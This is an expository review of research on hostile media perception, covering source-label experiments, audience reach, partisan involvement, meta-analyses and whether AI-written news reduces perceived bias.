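The explanations so far involve a mistake by the partisan, but part of the pattern could come from sound reasoning. Suppose the supporter believes that 80% of the sound evidence favours closing streets to cars, and reads a longer article that lists ten findings, five on each side. If a journalist drew ten findings at random from evidence like that, five or fewer would favour closure only about 3% of the time. The supporter can rightly conclude that the article is not a representative sample of the evidence as she understands it. An opponent who believes that 80% of the evidence is against closure can use the same calculation to conclude that the article underrepresents his side. At most one of them is right about the evidence, but both have reasoned soundly from their beliefs.

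This would also help explain why students in the Beirut study who felt better informed saw more bias against their side. Vallone and colleagues suggested that such viewers had more basis for noticing differences between the programmes and what they thought would be fairer coverage.

Preferring evidence that supports one's existing view can be reasonable too. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) used a formal model to work out when biased assimilation is compatible with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In a simple example with made-up numbers, a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She knows that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss.

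- A sound study would report "no deterrence" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, given what she believes. A worthless one would report it with probability 0.5.
- When she meets a study that reports no deterrence, the probability that it is sound is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%.
- For a study that reports deterrence, the same calculation gives 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%.

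She correctly rates the friendly study as much more likely to be sound, but the unfriendly study still lowers her confidence in deterrence from 90% to about 79%. Reading one friendly study of the same kind then brings it back to 90%. She therefore rates the studies unevenly, as in biased assimilation, without becoming more extreme, which is close to what Guess and Coppock found in practice.

The defence has limits, because the starting belief may be poorly founded. Ohio State University's *Think political news is biased?* describes a survey of some 3,000 people. William Eveland, a co-author of the survey, argues that people judge coverage against a baseline of what is fair, and that the people they talk to influence that baseline. A supporter who discusses Mill Street only with other supporters may sincerely believe that 80% of the evidence is on her side because she has never heard the rest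 of it.

The argument also doesn't explain why viewers in the Beirut study disagreed about how many references were favourable. A firm belief that Israel was, or wasn't, to blame is a reason to complain that the programmes should have contained different material, but not a reason to count the references differently. Existing distrust of the networks could justify some of the gap, by entitling a viewer to read an ambiguous remark as hostile, but only if the distrust were well founded, and each side distrusted the same programmes for opposite reasons.

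### What a clearer question could correct

The three explanations imply different results on a rating form. If selective recall is responsible, the problem is easy to fix by keeping the text on the page while people answer. If the two Mill Street readers are asked to mark each sentence that supports the closure and each one that opposes it, neither can overlook the half they would have forgotten by the next day, so their ratings should move closer together.

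When readers judge by different standards, the form should ask two questions instead of one. Both readers should answer yes to "Does the paragraph give both sides about the same space?" because they agree about its contents. They should still disagree on "Does it give each side the weight it deserves?" because they disagree about Mill Street itself. Better wording won't settle that disagreement, but it can keep it from affecting their answers about space. Whoever writes the form must then decide which of the two questions measures neutrality.

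Selective categorisation is harder to correct. Two readers can have the text in front of them, understand the question and answer honestly, yet still classify the six-month review in opposite ways. Marking the text sentence by sentence would show where they disagree, but not who is right. Asking them to be fair is unlikely to help much, because they think they already are. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, reduced biased assimilation more by getting people to consider possibilities that conflicted with their beliefs than by telling them to be fair and unbiased. A form could use this method by asking each reader how the review would have struck them if the council had been proposing to reopen the street to cars. However, their experiments concerned evidence and impressions of personality, so it is a guess that the method would work on ratings of news or AI answers.

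An approval question alone doesn't correct for any of this. One reader may have forgotten the asthma figure, another may think the review is a trick, and a third may think the shopkeepers' estimates are worthless. If all three tick "disagree", the form records the same number for each.

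## How does the source change the judgement?

Partisans in the debate over genetically modified food objected to a news story but not to the same information in a student essay, so their judgement must have depended on something besides the words. The name of the newspaper can matter too. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same text, attributing it to different sources, and comparing the ratings.

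### One article under two mastheads

*Group Allegiances and Perceptions of Media Bias* (Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, 2007) describes an experiment in which 212 Muslim and Christian students in Jakarta read an article of about 350 words on fighting between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia. Such clashes had recently killed some 2,000 people on the island of Ambon. The article, adapted from a real one, reported raids by both sides and 51 deaths, without commentary. Some students saw it under the masthead of *Republika*, a Muslim newspaper, some under that of *Suara Pembaruan*, a Christian one, and some with no masthead. Students who saw a masthead also learned the newspaper's religious alignment.

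The students rated the article on four nine-point scales, covering its overall bias, its case against each side, the editor's apparent views and its focus on each side's bad behaviour. The researchers combined the answers into one score, where 0 means fair, positive means biased against Christians and negative means biased against Muslims. The average was 0.47 under the Muslim masthead, −0.25 under the Christian one and 0.07 with no masthead. The standard deviation was about 1 in each condition, so swapping one masthead for the other moved the average by roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

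The students' own religion mattered to a similar degree. Christians averaged 0.40 and Muslims −0.12, although the Muslims' average did not differ significantly from zero. Nearly all of this difference came from students who identified strongly with their religion. Among them, Christians averaged 0.63 and Muslims −0.30, compared with 0.18 and 0.03 among those who identified less strongly.

Muslims and Christians responded to the mastheads in much the same way. The paper doesn't report an average for each combination of reader and masthead, but adding the two effects gives rough estimates.

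| | Muslim masthead | No masthead | Christian masthead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian readers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Muslim readers | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.47 |

On these estimates, Christians saw a definite bias against themselves in the Muslim newspaper and almost none in the Christian one. Muslims thought the article slightly favoured them when it came from the Muslim newspaper. A friendly name was therefore enough to remove hostile media perception. Without a masthead, both groups' estimates were still on the hostile side of zero. Few of the readers who saw no masthead were guessing at a source, since 89% of the Muslims and 79% of the Christians said they were unsure which kind of newspaper it was. Blind rating would have a similar limit, because it hides the source but leaves raters' allegiances in place.

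The students' expectations seem to explain the effect of the masthead. Before reading the article, those who would see a masthead rated how biased that newspaper generally was. They expected the Muslim newspaper to favour Muslims (1.30 on the same kind of scale) and the Christian one to favour Christians (−0.42). Once the researchers controlled for these expectations, the masthead no longer predicted how biased the article seemed. The 29 students who had never read the newspaper they were asked about had much the same expectations as the rest, so students did not need experience of a newspaper to form them.

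The procedure may have exaggerated the effect. Just before students read the article, the researchers told them about the newspaper's religious alignment and asked about its bias, which could have prompted them to look for bias. The researchers also excluded 23 students who misnamed the newspaper or didn't know its name. Some people said the question about the name had seemed so easy that they suspected the masthead was fake and tried to guess the real source. Their suspicion is a problem because label-swapping experiments depend on readers believing the label.

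### Fox News and CNN

American researchers have mostly compared Fox News, which has a conservative reputation, with CNN, which many Americans consider liberal. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Baum and Gussin (2008) had people evaluate a report on the 2004 presidential election attributed to Fox, CNN or a fictional station. *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* (Clayton, Davis and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who read the Fox version thought it more favourable to George W. Bush, relative to John Kerry, than people who read the identical CNN version. Liberals also found the Fox version more hostile than conservatives did, and the reverse was true of the CNN version, according to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*.

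A similar experiment by Turner included a control group that wasn't told the source. Good Authority's *Fair and balanced perceptions of TV news coverage* reports that students found the same stories more liberal with CNN's name attached than with no name, while Fox's name had the opposite effect. Without the control group, comparing Fox with CNN couldn't show whether both names affected viewers or only one did.

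The COVID-19 experiment by Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz shows how large the difference can be on a divisive subject. Participants first placed themselves on a seven-step scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They later rated neutral reports about Americans either protesting against social distancing orders or complying with them. The ratings ran from 0 (unbiased) to 4 (biased) and used eight words such as "balanced", "fair" and "trustworthy".

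Each step towards the conservative end of the scale raised perceived bias by 0.14 points when the protest story carried CNN's name and lowered it by 0.09 when it carried Fox's. Extreme conservatives would therefore see about 0.9 points more bias than extreme liberals in the CNN version, and about 0.5 points less in the Fox version. The story about compliance produced a similar pattern. The names had much less influence on what people said they would do. They affected willingness to share on social media only for the compliance story, and that effect was weak.

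Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz disagree with the Jakarta study about the role of expectations. Two to three weeks before the experiment, they asked participants how biased Fox and CNN were, and adjusting for the answers made almost no difference. They concluded that political motivation, not existing opinions of the outlets, caused the effect. The longer delay is an advantage because it made the questions less likely to make participants suspicious of the report. But the adjustment may not settle the matter, because an ordinary statistical control assumes that someone's opinion of CNN affects their rating equally whether the story carries CNN's name or Fox's. If that opinion matters only when the story carries CNN's name, the control will miss most of its influence.

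The studies also asked different questions. In Jakarta and in Turner's experiment, people said which way the content leaned, and opponents can agree about that. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz asked whether the coverage was fair and trustworthy, and the same source name moved liberals' and conservatives' answers in opposite directions. An approval question is closer to a question about fairness than to one about lean, so a source's name could widen the approval gap even if both sides agreed on where the source stands.

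### The home-town newspaper

Sports fans are partisans too, and their allegiances are easy to identify. In *An experimental investigation of news source and the hostile media effect*, Arpan and Raney (2003) gave 203 people a balanced story about their home-town college football team. The story appeared to come from the home-town newspaper, a newspaper in a rival university's town, or one in a neutral town.

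The ratings differed between the newspapers, but later accounts disagree about how. The *Handbook* reports that fans found the story less hostile in the home-town newspaper than in either of the others. Ariyanto and colleagues report that ratings of the story itself were the same for the home-town and rival newspapers, and that readers saw the most bias, against both teams, in the neutral town's newspaper. On either account, the neutral newspaper seemed more biased than the home-town one, so an outlet with no stake in a dispute may not look impartial to people who take a side.

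Ariyanto and colleagues suggest this may be because the story was about off-field problems at both universities' teams, which made the fans feel briefly united against outsiders. They would then have seen the rival town's newspaper as a fellow victim of the scandal and the neutral town's newspaper as an outsider.

### Reid's experiments and self-categorisation

Reid (2012) tested the idea that allegiances shift in this way. Self-categorisation theory explains the shift by proposing that people belong to many groups at once and that the situation determines which one they have in mind. A supporter of the Mill Street closure is also a resident of the town. During a public meeting about the closure, she thinks of herself as a supporter, notices how supporters differ from opponents, and judges a newspaper report by how well it fits what "we" believe. If the town floods the next day, she thinks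 of herself as a resident and counts the opponents as part of "us".

The theory predicts that hostile media perception will grow when people think of themselves as partisans and shrink when they think of an identity they share with their opponents. It also predicts that the perception will disappear when the source belongs to their own side, because they then read the text as coming from one of "us". Reid's three experiments supported all of these predictions.

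One of the experiments used a story that reported poll results. According to Nieman Lab, some readers were told that the poll came from the American Enterprise Institute, which the story described as a Republican organisation. They thought the story was biased towards Rudy Giuliani, a Republican, while readers given a source on the other side had the opposite impression. The amount of favouritism people saw depended on how strongly they identified with their party, not on which party it was, and strong partisans saw more bias even when it helped their own side. The Muslim students reacted similarly to the Muslim newspaper. When the source is friendly, readers may stop feeling attacked but still think the text is slanted.

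In Reid's final experiment, an open attack on Democrats seemed less biased when a Democrat had made it. Self-categorisation explains this as trust in a member of one's own group. But readers might also reason that a Democrat has little to gain from attacking Democrats and so is more likely to be sincere. Baum and Groeling (2008) found a similar pattern in an experiment and a national survey about the Iraq War. Statements that harmed the speaker's own party influenced opinion more than statements that did it no harm, and some messages could be more credible coming from an outlet that people saw as hostile than from a friendly one. If group trust explains Reid's result, only Democrats should give the Democratic critic more credit, but if readers are reasoning about the critic's motives, Republicans should too.

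Self-categorisation also does not fully explain the judgement when the source is unknown. A balanced report falls between the two sides' positions, so it is not obvious why a supporter of the closure would class it with the opponents rather than with her own side. Presumably she sees the journalist as an outsider, but that assumption needs separate evidence.

The evidence on strength of identification is mixed. The Jakarta results fit the theory, as does a 2001 study by Matheson and Dursun, in which Serbs and Muslims from Bosnia who identified more strongly with their group saw more hostility. But Ariyanto and colleagues note that neither a 1998 study of political partisans around an election nor Arpan and Raney's study of football fans found such a link. They suggest that identification matters mainly when the conflict is severe. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact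 and is based on only four studies.

Readers also do not necessarily find a source credible because it is on their own side. *Taking it from the team* (2018), a study of sports news that teams publish about themselves, found that even fans considered independent coverage more credible. A team's own website is clearly an in-group source for its fans, but the team has an obvious interest in flattering coverage.

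### When the words matter more than the name

The experiments that found the clearest effects of a source's name used balanced or neutral text, which gave readers little else to judge by. When the content takes sides, the name may matter less. Kaufhold (2024), in *Does Tribe Trump Facts?*, found that partisans saw the other side's content as hostile but did not see the outlets, Fox News and MSNBC, that way.

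Kaufhold's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an opposing outlet's name is enough to provoke hostility. It also contrasts with *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions*, where viewers disagreed more about a programme's host than about the story. Some of the conflict may arise because asking whether Fox is hostile is different from asking whether an article with Fox's name added is hostile. People can have a mild opinion of an outlet in general and still be suspicious of its report on a subject they care about. The result therefore doesn't refute the label-swapping experiments, but it suggests that their effects may not apply to content with an obvious slant.

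Clayton and colleagues ran a larger test, with 3,932 participants. They showed people a short excerpt about health care reform under Fox's name, CNN's name or no name. Half of the versions ended by correctly stating that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until 26 under new bills in Congress. The others ended by falsely stating that young adults would lose this cover at 18. The source mattered less than the information itself for both Democrats and Republicans, although the researchers had expected people to believe the false version more readily when it came from a friendly outlet.

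Two features of this experiment limit what it can show about perceived bias. First, the researchers chose a provision that both parties supported, to avoid a partisan reaction to the content. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz likewise found no significant source effect for their least divisive story, about a police officer saving a life. Second, Clayton and colleagues asked whether the information was accurate, and people can believe a report while resenting it. The fans in *Taking it from the team* considered stories that accused their team of wrongdoing both credible and biased.

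Mendez's *Killing the Messenger* presents a more direct challenge. In an experiment with 325 undergraduates, perceptions of bias followed the actual content of the news. Students assumed that the media were biased, but the bias they assumed was not linked to their partisanship. Such general cynicism would lower everyone's ratings without producing a gap between the sides.

Content and source can also act together. *A Hostile Sports Media?* (2017) tested how 219 Americans judged reports of their national team's games. Strong nationalism increased perceived hostility more after a loss than after a win. For perceived bias, this interaction between nationalism and the result was greater when the report came from a foreign newspaper.

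### Instead of reading, or while reading?

A source's name could influence ratings in two ways. Readers might use it as a shortcut, deciding that a Fox report must lean right without examining the sentences. Or they might read the whole report but interpret it differently because they expect a slant. Neither the *Handbook* nor Ariyanto and colleagues establish which of these happens.

The Jakarta results fit the shortcut and the other explanation equally well. Expectations accounted for the whole effect of the masthead, but a Christian who expects a Muslim newspaper to be unfair might either skim the article and tick "biased" or study every sentence and find insults. The statistical analysis would look the same in both cases.

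In Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz's police experiment, the subject of the story affected readers' judgements, so they weren't relying on the source's name alone. They may not have read closely, though, since the headline would have told them what kind of story it was. The result from Clayton and colleagues is stronger evidence of reading, because their true and false versions differed only in the last sentence.

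A more decisive experiment would vary when people learn the source. Half of the readers would see the name before reading the article, and half after reading it but before rating it. If readers use the name as a shortcut, it should affect both groups' ratings equally, since both know it when they give their rating. If the name changes how readers interpret each sentence, it should have more influence when they see it first. Readers could also mark each sentence as favourable or unfavourable to their side before giving an overall rating. If the name changed the overall rating but not the marks, readers would be using it as a shortcut.

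It can be reasonable for readers to consider a newspaper's name, because a short report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit something important, and the newspaper's record is reasonable evidence of what it tends to omit. But the students in Jakarta also judged whether the article focused too much on one side's bad behaviour. They could answer that from the 350 words in front of them, while the newspaper's name gave them no information about how much of the article described Muslim raids and how much described Christian ones.

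## Does the effect weaken with smaller audiences, lower stakes or free choice?

Partisans on genetically modified food objected to a news story but not to the same words in a student essay. Gunther and Schmitt suspected that this was because of perceived reach, which is how many other people a reader believes the content will reach and influence. Hundreds of thousands of people may read a newspaper story, while a student essay may be read only by the teacher who marks it. Other researchers have asked whether hostile media perception also weakens when people have less at stake, or when they can choose what to read or watch.

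### The same text for a large or a small audience

The partisans in the 2004 experiment were researchers who favoured biotechnology and members of a food cooperative that opposed genetically modified food, according to *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, from UW-Madison's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences. Neutral readers called the article fair and balanced. Some partisans saw the text presented as an article from *USA Today* and others as an essay for a university course.

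Krismer calculated the gap between the two sides' ratings for each version. It was 0.81 standard deviations in the hostile direction for the newspaper article and 0.12 for the essay, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. On this measure, the hostility disappeared but did not turn into biased assimilation, which would have made the figure negative. UW-Madison's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences reports that the pattern did reverse on some measures.

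Replacing a journalist's newspaper article with a student's essay changes the author as well as the audience, so the audience may not have caused the difference in results. Gunther and Liebhart (2006), in *Broad Reach or Biased Source?*, therefore varied the two separately. Krismer lists four effects from their experiment in two pairs: 0.02 and 0.50, then −0.16 and 0.55. The sample sizes in each pair add up to 314, so the pairs most likely describe the same 314 people, grouped once by audience and once by author. If so, both audience and author mattered. Widening the audience moved the two sides' ratings apart by either 0.48 or 0.71 standard deviations, and changing the author moved them apart by the other amount.

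Dohle and Hartmann (2008), in *Alles eine Frage hoher Reichweite?* ("All a question of wide reach?"), tested the idea on 230 students at a university in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, who were facing the introduction of tuition fees. The students read a commentary with equal numbers of arguments for and against fees. Some saw it as a clipping from one of two national newspapers, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* or the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and others saw it as an exercise written by a student for a journalism seminar. On average, the students guessed that each newspaper version had well over 200,000 readers and that the exercise had about 2,200. They then rated the text from 1 (entirely against fees) to 9 (entirely in favour).

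Supporters of fees rated the seminar exercise 5.66 on average and opponents rated it 4.85, so each group saw it as somewhat closer to its own view. When the text seemed to come from a newspaper, both groups averaged 5.02, almost exactly neutral. The larger audience made the text seem less friendly but not hostile. The change was statistically significant but small, and came mainly from the supporters.

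The table shows the German results on the same scale as Krismer's and adds Brubaker's 2012 dissertation on hostile perceptions online, another study from the meta-analysis. Positive numbers mean each side saw the text as less favourable to itself than its opponents did.

| Experiment | Large audience | Small audience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunther and Schmitt | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Gunther and Liebhart | 0.50 or 0.55 | 0.02 or −0.16 | 0.48 or 0.71 |
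| Dohle and Hartmann | 0.00 | −0.62 | 0.62 |
| Brubaker | 0.52 | 0.50 and 0.55 | about 0 |

In three of the four experiments, the larger audience shifted ratings by roughly half to seven tenths of a standard deviation. The American partisans started near zero and moved to seeing hostility, while the German students started out seeing support and moved to neutral. A larger audience seems to push judgements in the hostile direction, but whether people end up seeing hostility also depends on where they started.

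The German students may have started from a friendlier position because, although they were interested in tuition fees, few of them strongly supported fees. They may also have assumed that a fellow student shared their opinion, in which case the result would be partly due to who the author was. Dohle and Hartmann found no significant difference between the seminar and newspaper versions in how far readers trusted the author's work. But people can trust a student and a journalist equally and still guess that the student is on their side.

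Gunther, Miller and Liebhart's 2009 study shows the same kind of shift with three sizes of audience. The 152 participants, who were Native American or sympathetic to Native concerns, read about genetically modified wild rice, a controversial subject for Native people in the upper Midwest. The text seemed less favourable to their side when its apparent circulation was larger, and *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* notes that it seemed less favourable in a national newspaper than in a regional one. Overall, though, the participants still tended to see the text as favouring their own view. They were all on the same side of the issue, so the study can't show whether their opponents would have shifted in the other direction.

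A message's reach should worry people only if they find the message unwelcome. Gunther, Edgerly and colleagues (2012) tested this with committed opponents of childhood vaccination and a neutral comparison group. Participants read information with one of three degrees of slant, attributed to one of two sources. As the researchers expected, the opponents saw hostility in the balanced version. But according to the *Handbook*, perceived reach made no difference to the neutral participants, or to the opponents when the text was slanted in their favour. General suspicion of newspapers would not explain this, since it should affect neutral readers too.

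### Do partisans fear that others will be swayed?

The usual explanation for these results starts from the third-person effect, which W. Phillips Davison described in 1983. People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves. A supporter of the Mill Street closure who reads about the shopkeepers' losses in a school project has only her own opinion to consider. When she reads the same paragraph in the local newspaper, she thinks of undecided neighbours who might read it less carefully, and even the neutral sentence about a six-month review starts to look like a problem.

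Gunther and Schmitt found some support for this when they compared how partisans judged the text's influence on themselves with how they judged its influence on a broader audience. However, those answers can't establish whether fear of the text's influence on others causes perceived hostility or results from it. Someone who already thinks an article is slanted will naturally expect it to mislead other people.

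Dohle and Hartmann tried a more specific test. Earlier research had found that people think an audience is easier to influence when it is unlike themselves. If fear of influence causes hostile media perception, readers who think the rest of the audience is different from them should see the coverage as more hostile. The researchers asked students to describe themselves and the other readers on six traits, including age, wealth and education, and examined the answers of those who had read a newspaper version.

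Of the six traits tested, only education showed anything like the predicted pattern. Supporters of fees who thought other readers' education differed from their own rated the article 4.64, a slight slant against fees. Those who thought it was the same rated it 5.54, a slight slant in favour. Opponents did not show the pattern. With six traits, one could easily produce a result like this by chance, and it fell well short of significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

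Huge and Glynn (2010) found that hostile media perception weakened during a campaign for governor as the race became less competitive. The *Handbook* suggests that people who were confident of winning worried less about the media's influence. That would also fit the experiment after the 1980 election, when Carter and Reagan supporters already knew the result and showed no general tendency to see coverage as hostile. However, Huge and Glynn asked about news coverage in general, which changes along with the polls, so people may have been judging different reports as the race went on.

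A cleaner experiment would keep the author and audience size the same and vary only whether the readers could still be persuaded. For example, partisans could judge an article about a referendum after being told either that its readers would vote the next day or that they had already voted. If fear of influence causes the effect, partisans should see less hostility when the readers have already voted. This matters because perceived reach includes both the number of readers and the influence on them, and most of the experiments changed only the apparent number.

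### How much weight the pooled result on reach can bear

Krismer divided the 46 effects in the 2020 meta-analysis into those where the material seemed to reach a broad audience and those where it explicitly did not. The 41 broad-audience effects averaged 0.71, and the low-reach effects were 0.41 lower (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.72). On its own, this difference would be statistically significant (*p* of about .01). But Krismer tested several possible influences at once, which makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Correcting for this raised *p* to .07, just above the usual threshold of .05.

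Krismer concluded that hostile media perception does not depend on audience size. This is too strong, because a difference that misses the corrected significance threshold does not show that the two groups are the same. The best single estimate is that limiting the audience removes more than half of the effect.

The estimate is also fragile because only five of the effects were coded as low reach, and they came from three studies. Two of the five were from Brubaker's dissertation, the one study where reach made no difference. Two more came from Gunther and Liebhart, and if their 314 participants do appear twice, one of those "low-reach" effects is the result for one of the article's stated authors, averaged over both audience sizes. Krismer's total would then include even less evidence about reach.

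The separate experiments are more persuasive than the pooled figure because they changed the apparent audience while keeping the text the same, and the German study, which was not in Krismer's analysis, found a shift of similar size. It is fairly well established that partisans see a text as less friendly to their side when it appears in a newspaper than in a student's coursework. It is less certain that the number of readers is the main reason, because only some of the experiments varied the audience separately from the author.

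### What counts as having something at stake?

People can be involved in an issue in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together. In the Mill Street dispute, a cyclist who believes on principle that towns should discourage driving has value-relevant involvement. A shopkeeper whose income depends on passing cars has outcome-relevant involvement. A member of the campaign for closure may be involved mainly through group identification, and take criticism of the campaign as criticism of herself. Other people simply hold an extreme opinion, or get angry whenever the subject comes up.

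The *Handbook* describes research on which of these produces hostile media perception. Choi, Yang and Chang (2009) found that among students in South Korea, value-relevant involvement predicted it but outcome-relevant involvement did not. In the study of wild rice, Gunther, Miller and Liebhart found that people who identified more strongly with the group judged the text less favourably, while those with more extreme attitudes judged it more favourably. The two had opposite effects even though researchers often use either one to identify committed partisans.

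Emotion may matter separately from how important people consider an issue (their cognitive involvement). In *The Affective Underpinnings of Hostile Media Perceptions*, Matthes (2013) used three surveys and found that emotional arousal, or specific emotions about the issue, helped to explain hostile media perception even after accounting for cognitive involvement. But surveys cannot easily establish the direction of this relationship. People might see hostility because they are angry, or be angry because they have spent months reading coverage they consider unfair.

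These findings agree more than they first appear to. The *Handbook* notes that value-relevant involvement resembles group membership in some ways, since both people's values and their groups are part of who they are. On this view, hostile media perception is a reaction to a threat to identity more than a concern about practical consequences, and such a threat might well also make people angry. The tuition fee experiment also fits this explanation. The students faced a direct financial cost and rated their interest in the subject at 7.56 out of 9, but they saw no hostility in the newspaper versions.

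The UPS strike is harder to interpret because the managers and Teamsters who saw hostility in a balanced article had a practical interest in the settlement and also belonged to opposing organisations with a long history of conflict. Researchers would need to separate the effects of practical interest and group conflict, for example by comparing union members whose pay depended on the settlement with members of the same union whose pay did not.

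Studies of the general public usually find weaker hostile media perception than studies that recruit from interest groups. Dohle and Hartmann describe a survey about the 1990 German election in which most voters thought the coverage was balanced overall, though more thought the media favoured a party they disliked than thought it favoured their own. Litovsky's weak result in the United States fits this pattern, since those readers cared little about the conflict.

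In the 2026 survey by van Erkel and colleagues, strong party identifiers were especially likely to think misinformation targeted their own party. This fits the earlier work on group identification, but the survey concerned misinformation rather than hostile media perception, and it could not vary how involved people were.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree about involvement

Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis found that involvement increased hostile media perception (regression coefficient *b* = .176, *p* = .045). They coded samples from interest groups as high involvement, random samples as low, and samples in between as medium. They still found hostile media perception at relatively low involvement.

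That result is only just significant, and Krismer criticised the coding behind it because a random sample of Americans may contain many people who care deeply about abortion or an election. Hansen and Kim also gave too little detail about their coding decisions for anyone else to repeat them reliably. Krismer instead counted a study as high involvement if the researchers had measured attitudes on a scale from one side to the other and kept only people near the ends. All other studies counted as low involvement.

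On this coding, involvement made no significant difference, and the average was higher for low involvement (0.81) than for high (0.62), the opposite of what was expected. The reason is fairly clear from the list of studies, where some groups directly involved in a conflict were coded as low. The UPS managers and Teamsters, who had just been through a strike, counted as low because the researchers had recruited them by their jobs, not by the strength of their opinions. The Serbs and Muslims from Bosnia in Matheson and Dursun's 2001 study of the war there also counted as low.

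Without weighting for study size, the effects average 0.45 in the high-involvement group and 0.73 in the low-involvement group. Moving three effects, two from the UPS study and one from the Bosnian study, into the high group changes the averages to 0.53 and 0.50. Because three debatable classification decisions can remove the whole difference between the groups, the original comparison is weak evidence about the influence of involvement. The reclassified averages aren't a valid measure of that influence either, since the studies were moved after their results were known.

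Krismer's rule also measures how extreme people's attitudes are, and in the wild rice study this kind of involvement was associated with more favourable judgements. If extreme attitudes reduce perceived hostility and group identification increases it, a meta-analysis that sorts studies by extremity could find no effect, or a negative one, even though group identification has a large effect.

Sorting studies into two groups loses information too, as Krismer acknowledged. People with mild and fairly strong preferences may both fall into the low group, which hides any difference between them. Highly involved samples also tend to come from different studies than less involved ones, and differences in topic, text or questions could hide the effect of involvement or be mistaken for it.

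Comparisons within a single study avoid much of this problem. In Jakarta, nearly all of the difference between Muslim and Christian readers came from those who identified strongly with their religion. In the UPS study, students with a mild preference for either side read the same article as the managers and Teamsters and did not see it as hostile. Earlier studies of an election and of football fans, however, found no link between group identification and the effect. These comparisons are still better evidence than either meta-analysis that some form of involvement matters, but which form matters most is still unclear.

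### When people choose what to watch

In most experiments on hostile media perception, participants must read or watch whatever the researchers give them, whereas at home they could change the channel. Arceneaux, Johnson and Murphy (2012), in *Polarized Political Communication, Oppositional Media Hostility, and Selective Exposure*, studied how having this choice affects oppositional media hostility, the suspicion and antagonism towards the news media that openly partisan television can produce in viewers. Participants who could choose what to watch perceived less hostility than those who could not.

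Choice might produce this result without changing anyone's opinion of a programme. Suppose ten viewers have to watch a host they disagree with, and each rates the media's hostility at 8 out of 10. Given a choice, six of them switch to a cookery programme and, because nothing in it annoys them, rate the media's hostility at 4. The average falls to 5.6, even though the four who kept watching the host are as annoyed as before. Alternatively, being able to leave might make people more relaxed about the host even when they stay, so that they judge the same content more generously. Either explanation would lower the average.

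To separate them, researchers need to know what each participant would have chosen. Arceneaux and Johnson (2015), in *How Does Media Choice Affect Hostile Media Perceptions?*, developed an experiment that accounts for whether viewers prefer entertainment, partisan cable news or mainstream broadcast news. Researchers can then compare people who would have watched a programme anyway with people who would have avoided it.

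Mende's 2008 bachelor's thesis, *Testing the hostile media effect under selective exposure*, also concerned choice, since selective exposure means seeking out material that one expects to agree with. Krismer took one effect from it, 0.92, which was higher than the overall average and had a confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.46. This is evidence of hostile media perception, but it doesn't show whether choice made it stronger or weaker. The effect also came from only 58 participants, recruited from a group that seemed likely to care about the issue. Krismer did not test choice as a possible influence, so there is no pooled estimate to compare with these results, and the evidence for choice is weaker than the evidence for reach or involvement.

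Outside the laboratory, people also choose their news partly because of the hostility they have already perceived in the media. The *Handbook* cites a 2007 study by Morris, in which people who thought the mainstream media were against them were more likely than others to rely mainly on Fox News. Other studies found a similar preference for like-minded sources among readers of political blogs and among both believers and disbelievers in climate change.

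People who choose friendly media may still perceive it as hostile. *Hostile Media Perceptions of Friendly Media Do Reinforce Partisanship* (Kleinnijenhuis, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) combined a media content analysis with a long-term survey of the same people. The results suggest that partisans turn to like-minded media but continue to perceive hostility, and that both the choice and the perception affect how they vote.

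## Do people judge AI answers as they judge the news?

Partisans who object to a balanced report often suspect that the journalist is on the other side. A report attributed to a computer program might escape that suspicion, because a program doesn't vote. Researchers tested this idea first on automated news and later on chatbots.

### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that content is objective because a machine produced or selected it. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) traces the idea to a 2001 study by Sundar and Nass, whose participants found news more credible when they thought a machine had chosen it than when they thought a journalist had. The shortcut is unreliable because people write the material the machine learns from, and anyone who keeps that in mind may expect the machine to repeat human biases.

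In 2021, Cloudy, Banks and Bowman showed partisans a Facebook preview of a news story about abortion, with a neutral headline announcing findings from a new report. When the story appeared to come from an AI journalist, people applied the machine heuristic more, and those who applied it more saw less hostile bias. The reduction was greater among people with more extreme attitudes. *AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) reports two follow-up experiments, with 235 and 279 American adults, that found the same chain of effects for stories about abortion and COVID-19 vaccine mandates. The strength of the chain depended on how far the source's politics were from the reader's, but in different ways for the two issues.

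These are indirect effects, which can exist even if the byline leaves the final ratings unchanged. For example, an AI byline might lower perceived bias by half a point because people think machines are impartial, but raise it by half a point because they think machines are careless. Waddell (2019) found that naming an AI as co-author made an article seem less biased, which raised its credibility, but also made the author seem less human, which lowered it.

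The headline in the 2021 experiment also contained no arguments for or against abortion, so partisans had little to object to.

### A balanced article and a set of headlines

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* reports two preregistered experiments, run in September and November 2022 with 408 and 789 Americans. Everyone read the same full *USA Today* article on gun regulation, with three arguments on each side. The byline credited a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both.

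The AI byline lowered perceived hostile bias by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.38 in the second, or roughly 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Naming the AI and the journalist together had no significant overall effect in either experiment. The researchers suggest that readers may have suspected the journalist of using only the convenient parts of what the AI supplied.

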